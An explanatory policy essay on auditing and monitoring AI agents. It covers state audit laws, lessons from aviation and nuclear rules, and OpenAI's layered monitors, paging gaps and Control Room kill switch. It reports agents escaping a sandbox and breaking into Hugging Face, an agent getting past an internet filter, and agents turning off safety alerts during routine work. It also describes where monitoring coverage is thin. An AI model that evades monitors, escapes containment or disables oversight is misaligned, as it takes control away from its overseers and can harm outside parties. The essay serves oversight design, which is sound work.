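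From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main duties, including following its own policy, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain any material failures. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

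The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. State officials receive the report with the developer's redactions. The auditor must have the technical skill to do the work, but the law does not require her to decide whether the policy is good enough. If the developer promises in its policy to monitor 5% of research agents' work and does so, the auditor can report full compliance.

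Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would disqualify an auditor. The developer may pay for the audit as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

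California and New York also considered requiring audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, with the delay meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. New York also dropped an audit requirement during negotiations, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026).

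### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Rules for particular industries can require more specific evidence. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. The duty applied if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company could not leave out a crash on the grounds that the system had returned control to the driver just before impact.

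The company has little discretion over whether such a crash counts, unlike a developer deciding whether a model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk. But the order does not require a company to monitor its vehicles or fit them with recorders, and the deadline starts when the company learns of the crash. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data will probably learn of and report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. NHTSA also warns that the totals are not adjusted for how far the vehicles drive. A company may therefore have many reports because its cars are dangerous, its fleet is large or its monitoring is good.

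The reporting duty is also less secure than one set by statute. NHTSA created it by order, had amended it three times by 2025, and could loosen or withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

### AI in European aviation

The AI Act leaves most aviation safety rules to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In guidance from 2024, EASA asked companies seeking approval for a machine-learning system to monitor whether the system was operating within its intended limits. It also asked them to record the data needed to check the system's safety in service and explain its behaviour afterwards. This is more specific than Article 12 of the AI Act, because the company must decide in advance what an investigator would need.

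In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covered systems that assist people or work with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. The proposal is not binding, and even EASA's adopted guidance usually lets a company show that a different method meets the same requirement. But the company would have to convince EASA before using the system, whereas a developer of hiring software assesses its own compliance.

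### Cost, privacy and flexibility

One reasonable objection from the developers and customers that these laws bind is that records, reports and audits cost money, especially if every state has its own rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Pozza, Scott and White cite New York's 72-hour deadline as one way the RAISE Act departs from California's law and adds another standard.

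Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois replied that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reports. The three laws also overlap so much that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. All three let developers meet reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted. The largest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can probably afford an annual audit.

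The penalties may be too small to matter to these companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue. If thorough monitoring costs more than the likely penalties, the developer has little financial reason to keep its promise. The EU's maximum penalty for the same developer would be about $600 million.

Privacy is a stronger objection to logging in hiring than in tests of AI agents. The shop's logs could contain the employment histories of 1,000 applicants, which a thief could steal. A record of how the recruiter worked would also let her employer monitor her. But without logs, a woman whom the software ranked unfairly would have much less evidence of it. The provider could reduce the risk by storing applicants' names separately and limiting who can open the logs. According to Orrick, the July amendment to the AI Act makes it easier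 to process personal data to detect bias.

The best argument for letting developers write their own policies is that AI changes faster than legislation, while a developer can update its policy within days. A law written in 2023 might have required chatbot tests that are of little use for evaluating many agents working together. Even the 10^26 threshold could become a poor guide to which models are dangerous, so California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year.

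A legislature could let developers choose their methods and still require them to answer specific questions. New York comes closest to this, because DIGIT can add reporting requirements without a new law. DIGIT could ask each developer what share of its coding, research and testing agents' work it monitors, how it measured that share, and how quickly a person sees an alert. A developer could still choose to monitor only, say, 40% of its research agents' work, but it would have to measure that share and report it to the state.

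## How can monitoring be built so that it is hard to skip?

AI laws let most companies decide how much of their agents' work to monitor. A company that decides to monitor all of it must also decide what happens if the monitor breaks in a busy week. Under the rules at airlines and nuclear plants, staff may carry on without some equipment, but only under conditions set before it failed.

### Deciding in advance what may be missing

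An airliner has thousands of parts, and often a few of them don't work. Airlines use a minimum equipment list, which the regulator approves, to determine which faults an aircraft can fly with. This way, airlines don't have to cancel a safe flight for every fault, and captains don't have to decide alone, weighing each fault against a full cabin and a departure time.

In the United States, the minimum equipment list names the items that are allowed to be out of order during a flight and the precautions that mechanics or pilots must then take. It sets a deadline for repairs, commonly three, ten or 120 days. Anything that affects the aircraft's airworthiness and isn't on the list must work before departure. The captain can refuse to fly an aircraft that meets the list's requirements, but can't waive them.

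Some entries also prevent two related safeguards from being out of order at the same time. The standard US entry for a cockpit voice recorder lets an airline operate a plane with the recorder out of order for up to three days of flying, provided the flight data recorder works. A similar rule at Southall would have kept the train from running with both of its protective systems off.

US nuclear plants have limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum equipment and performance needed to run the reactor safely. If a plant stops meeting one of these conditions, the operators must shut the reactor down or take the steps that its licence permits. For example, a plant may typically run for 72 hours with one of its two sets of emergency cooling equipment out of service. If the operators haven't repaired it by then, they typically have six hours to stop the chain reaction.

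Air traffic rules and plant operating rules both leave staff some discretion but limit it. Air traffic controllers must judge for themselves when they are too busy to give a traffic advisory, and they must do so when they have the least time to think. A plant manager whose cooling equipment fails already knows how long the plant may keep running, because that limit is set in advance.

### A list for a broken AI monitor

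The online shop could write a similar list for its AI agent.

| What has failed | What the agent may still do | Precaution | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts arrive more than 30 minutes late | Any work except on logins, payments and customers' data | A developer checks the monitor's results every hour | Three days |
| The monitor is down | Write changes but not release them | A developer reads each change in full before releasing it | 24 hours |
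| Nobody is on duty to answer alerts | Finish its current task | The software holds all releases | Until somebody comes on duty |
| The monitor and the log are both down | Nothing | The software stops the agent | None allowed |

Suppose the monitor crashes at four o'clock on the Thursday before the holiday sales, with 60 changes waiting. Without a list, a manager might tell the developers to release everything and repair the monitor next week. If they follow the list, the agent keeps writing while one developer reads the changes at 12 minutes each. She can read 40 in the eight working hours before the deadline, so she starts with the ones the sales need most. If the monitor is still down at four on Friday, the software stops the agent, so the stop doesn't depend on someone being willing to order it.

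This would make 20 of the shop's changes late. The shop could let someone extend the deadline once, but that person should not be responsible for the sales figures.

### What OpenAI now has to monitor

Much of OpenAI's monitoring has become compulsory since the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement has covered all use with tools since 7 August.

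By late October OpenAI was monitoring all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It monitored most work for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) said that the company monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

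A rule that depends on a model's capability can fail if the company misjudges it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The August rule would have covered that model only if OpenAI had rated it as capable as Sol. The November rule is safer in this respect because it depends on whether a model uses tools, which is easier to establish. But OpenAI still decides which models count as frontier models, and it can change its rules.

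### How a suspicious action reaches a person

OpenAI described its expanded system on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use.
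3. An investigating agent examines suspicious cases in more detail.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside evidence.

The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity the classifiers did not flag. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer.

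The random 5% lets OpenAI estimate how many violations the classifiers miss. If the reviewer finds three violations in it, the classifiers have probably missed about 60 in total, assuming the reviewer recognises every violation. With only three findings, the true number could plausibly be between about 12 and 175.

OpenAI's most serious alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Under the August rule, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff let the ExploitGym tests continue after an alert. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

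Most of this monitoring is asynchronous, partly because a model that earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals cheating may learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. This keeps the monitor useful, but because the monitoring is asynchronous, an agent can act before the monitor has finished.

### The escape on 20 September

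On 20 September, soon after the new system was in place, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Because it was a Sunday, the response probably depended on paging staff outside working hours.

Stopping the run took much longer. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, about five times as long as the August rule allowed if the alert was in the most serious class.

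OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. It added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Under a current rule described in the article, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects a research model reaching the internet.

The incident is better evidence that OpenAI's monitors work than a simulation would be, because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do. It is also evidence that detection was no longer the slowest step, since instant detection would have shortened the incident by only 15 minutes. An automatic stop could have shortened it by more than two hours.

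### Nights, weekends and customers

OpenAI doesn't alert staff about all monitored work at all hours. Diario TI reports that false alarms make this impractical, and gives the arrangements as of late October:

| Work | When an alert can page staff |
|---|---|
| Training of frontier models | At any hour |
| Other monitored work | During working hours |
| Internal Codex traffic | Paging is off |

A 40-hour working week covers about 24% of the week. If an alert arrives just after six on Friday evening and staff return at nine on Monday, it waits about 63 hours. OpenAI can pause some work automatically after a critical alert, and was developing a safeguard that would pause work if nobody dismissed such an alert within 30 minutes. Until that safeguard works everywhere, the response to an alert can depend on when it arrives.

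The agents' break-in at Hugging Face began during an evaluation on Saturday 11 July. Under the October arrangements, alerts about an evaluation would page staff only in working hours. OpenAI may have good reason to give frontier training priority, but this leaves evaluations with less protection at weekends.

Monitoring of outside customers is more limited. OpenAI monitors their use of models above its critical cybersecurity threshold when the models use tools, but not on every developer interface. It doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the service supports it, the system can pause a conversation and ask the user to review it. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their security teams, so the customer decides whether anyone reads them.

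### OpenAI's claims and outside checks

OpenAI also replayed the July incident to test its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to intervene. The replay has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's August estimate, since it tests improved monitors on an incident the company had already studied.

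| Subject | OpenAI's claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of July | Alert about 30 minutes after the escape | No published independent validation |
| Internal Codex traffic | It monitors all of it | METR and Redwood found gaps in an earlier version |
| Stopping research work | Takes at most 35 seconds after an instruction | No published independent test results |

METR and Redwood reported that 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring before the expansion. Diario TI adds that about 10% of that eligible traffic may have gone unreviewed between May and July, which would mean that a monitor examined roughly 89% of all Codex traffic.

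METR first reported that OpenAI had fixed all the vulnerabilities, then corrected this on 29 October. OpenAI now says it has fixed most of them and is still working on one. A new outside test of the expanded system would be more useful than further replays of July, especially if the testers could choose when to run it. OpenAI has not published the monitors' detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how often a monitored agent goes undetected.

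### Who controls the check

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine software work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

A person or AI agent doing a task should not control the monitoring of it. On the ship BBC Marmara, the officers who found the watch alarm a nuisance also had access to its key. An AI agent could cause a similar problem without wanting to escape oversight, because it may treat the monitor as ordinary software that it can change to finish a task. Denying the agent permission to change the monitor is more reliable than telling it not to, because an agent can misread an instruction.

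OpenAI acknowledged a gap in how it enforced monitoring on work that its agents start themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the company updated an automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case on monitoring, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, for every category of work. It plans to automatically terminate any work that does not meet this requirement.

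Safety cases put the burden of proof on the people who want to do the work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in September that documents of this kind should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases an aspiration, because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

It also matters who approves a safety case, because a research team that could approve its own would face the same pressure as before. OpenAI says its safety advisory group may review decisions on whether protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The word "may" leaves some discretion over whether a review happens. A stronger rule would require a review outside the research team for every test in which a model can use hacking tools.

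### On by default and closed on failure

If a researcher has to remember to attach a monitor to each new experiment, some experiments will run without one. A better default is to block the model from running until the experiment has a monitor.

Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November, can enforce this kind of rule. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. A researcher's program gets a job number from Control Room and includes it in every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room before it answers, and refuses the request if a monitor or a person has stopped the job. All research in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

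OpenAI's stop check is in the inference engine because researchers constantly write and change their own programs. A stop button in each program would fail whenever somebody forgot to include it or made a mistake. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that OpenAI has far fewer versions of its inference software than researchers have programs, so it can maintain the check in fewer places.

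OpenAI's Control Room fails closed, meaning that the engines refuse all requests for model output if Control Room becomes unavailable. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also searches continuously for models running outside the system. Running a model there would otherwise be an obvious way to avoid the mandatory checkpoint.

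The 35-second limit starts only when a person or a monitor gives the order to stop. In September, the slow part was deciding whether to give that order. Control Room would have helped if the monitor had sent the order automatically, but it would not have resolved the staff's confusion.

Stopping a job also doesn't undo what it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program may keep running, but it can't get more output from the model. If an agent has already launched a program that copies files, the copying might continue until someone stops that program too. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

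### Waivers that expire

Some exceptions to monitoring are unavoidable, but a company can make them expire automatically. If a manager suspends a monitor for three days instead of switching it off indefinitely, it comes back on when the three days end unless someone acts to keep it off.

Suppose the shop grants ten waivers a month. If they have no end date and staff forget to cancel half of them, 60 will still be open after a year. If each one expires after three days, about a tenth of a month, an average of one will be open.

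Managers can still renew waivers repeatedly. The shop could require a more senior person to approve the second renewal and the owner to approve the third. The approver should also compare each exception with the original rule rather than the previous waiver. Otherwise, the standard could loosen as it did for NASA's O-rings.

### Counting the work that no monitor saw

To measure how much of its agents' work is monitored, a company needs to count that work independently of the monitor. Control Room could help OpenAI do this, since every research request passes through the same check. OpenAI could compare the total number of requests with the number that a monitor examined, and report the result separately for coding, training and evaluation.

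The shop would also need to test whether alerts reach someone. It could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous action into its agent's work and time the response. Some of these tests should happen at night, at weekends and just before a big release, because a test on an ordinary weekday morning would show little about how people respond at those times.

### Protecting the log

An agent or developer who can edit a log can remove the evidence of a mistake. The shop should therefore send each entry to a separate system immediately, and let the agent add entries but not change or delete them.

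The shop can also make tampering visible by including in each new log entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder could recalculate all the later codes, so the shop should regularly copy the latest code to a system that the intruder can't reach.

None of this helps if the log leaves out important events. The last layer of OpenAI's monitoring partly deals with this by comparing an agent's transcript with network records that the agent did not write. The shop could similarly compare the agent's account of its work with the database's record of who opened which orders.

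### Slowing the agent down

When an agent works faster than people can review, a company can slow the agent instead of weakening the review. Suppose the shop's software starts no new tasks while ten or more changes are waiting for approval. The developer can read five an hour, so a change usually waits about two hours at most. Changes the agent was already writing when the limit was reached can wait longer.

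The limit gives the developer a new reason to rush, because the whole team can see that the agent is waiting for her. A second developer could reread one in 20 of the changes she approves, chosen at random, so that the shop would notice if she began to miss more faults when the queue was full.

The same approach could reduce the danger of alerts that nobody answers at weekends. If OpenAI can't have staff ready at all hours to respond to alerts about hacking tests, it could run the riskiest tests only when staff are on duty. Testing would take longer, but the company already accepted large delays in August, when it kept many jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

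### When it is safer to carry on

Stopping isn't always the safe choice. Electric locks on emergency exits normally open when the power fails, because trapping people in a fire is worse than letting a thief in. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so its operators must keep the cooling running.

For an AI agent, the choice depends on what each hour of stopping would cost. Let r be the number of dangerous events the agent causes per hour, q the share that the monitor would have stopped, H the harm from each event, and D the harm from an hour without the agent. Stopping is better when

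rqH > D

Suppose the shop's agent causes a dangerous event once every 1,000 hours on average, each event does $200,000 of harm, and the monitor would stop half of them. Running the agent for an hour without the monitor then adds an average of $100 in harm. If the agent is redesigning a product page, an hour's delay probably costs less than that, so it should stop. If it is blocking thieves who are stealing $10,000 an hour, it should carry on without the monitor.

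People are likely to exaggerate D when a deadline is close, so the shop should decide in advance which tasks may continue, and could also set limits on them. For instance, while the software calls a developer, the agent might be allowed to block suspicious logins but not to change code. An agent halfway through moving a database might be allowed to finish the move but not to start anything new, because stopping partway could leave customers' orders split between two systems.

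A hospital has a similar reason to keep a sepsis warning model running if the software that monitors its accuracy fails. Doctors should know that the monitoring has stopped, but switching off the warnings could harm a patient sooner than a gradual loss of accuracy would.

### What compulsory monitoring costs

Monitoring can require a lot of computing power, but old figures are a poor guide to how much. The extra computing for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers has fallen from over 20% in 2025 to the roughly 1% that Srikumar and Nguyen report. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its agents took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though this varied widely between kinds of work. These figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's monitors follow an agent's reasoning and actions over long tasks, not just its output.

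A cheap first check can save most of the cost. Let a be the cost of the first check and b the cost of a full review, both as a share of the computing power monitored. If the first check flags a share f of the work and the company also reviews a random share r of the rest, the total cost is

a + [f + r(1 − f)]b

In an invented example, the first check takes 0.5% and a full review takes 20%. If 3% of the work is flagged and 5% of the rest is reviewed at random, the total is about 2.1%. Reviewing everything in full would take 20%, but would not depend on the first check.

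Using a smaller model as the reviewer also saves money. But OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two other versions of GPT-5.6, partly because OpenAI had written the instructions with Sol in mind.

Delay depends on whether the monitor has to approve an action before it runs. If a task involves 500 commands and each check takes ten seconds, checking them all in advance adds about 83 minutes. If only 20 of the commands would be hard to undo, the company could check those in advance and the rest afterwards, which would add just over three minutes.

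Storage can become expensive too. Srikumar and Nguyen think it would be impractical for a bank to keep every reasoning step and tool call of the agents that sign up its customers. They suggest recording less detail and monitoring high-stakes work more heavily. They also point out that computer security teams learned to sample network traffic, for example by logging one packet in 1,000. But a log of one in every 1,000 of the shop agent's actions would almost certainly omit the deleted line. To investigate particular incidents, a company needs complete records of at least the actions that can do serious harm.

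False alarms take up staff members' time and disrupt their sleep, as OpenAI's limits on paging show. If the system pauses automatically, false alarms can also interrupt useful work, so a company should test automatic pauses on past work before relying on them.

Monitoring an agent can also involve reading what people write to it. An employee's conversation with a coding agent might mention a colleague's illness, and a customer's might contain trade secrets. OpenAI honours agreements not to retain some customers' data, which can leave its monitors with less context. A company can reduce the intrusion by scanning all conversations with software, showing people only the flagged parts, and recording who opened them.
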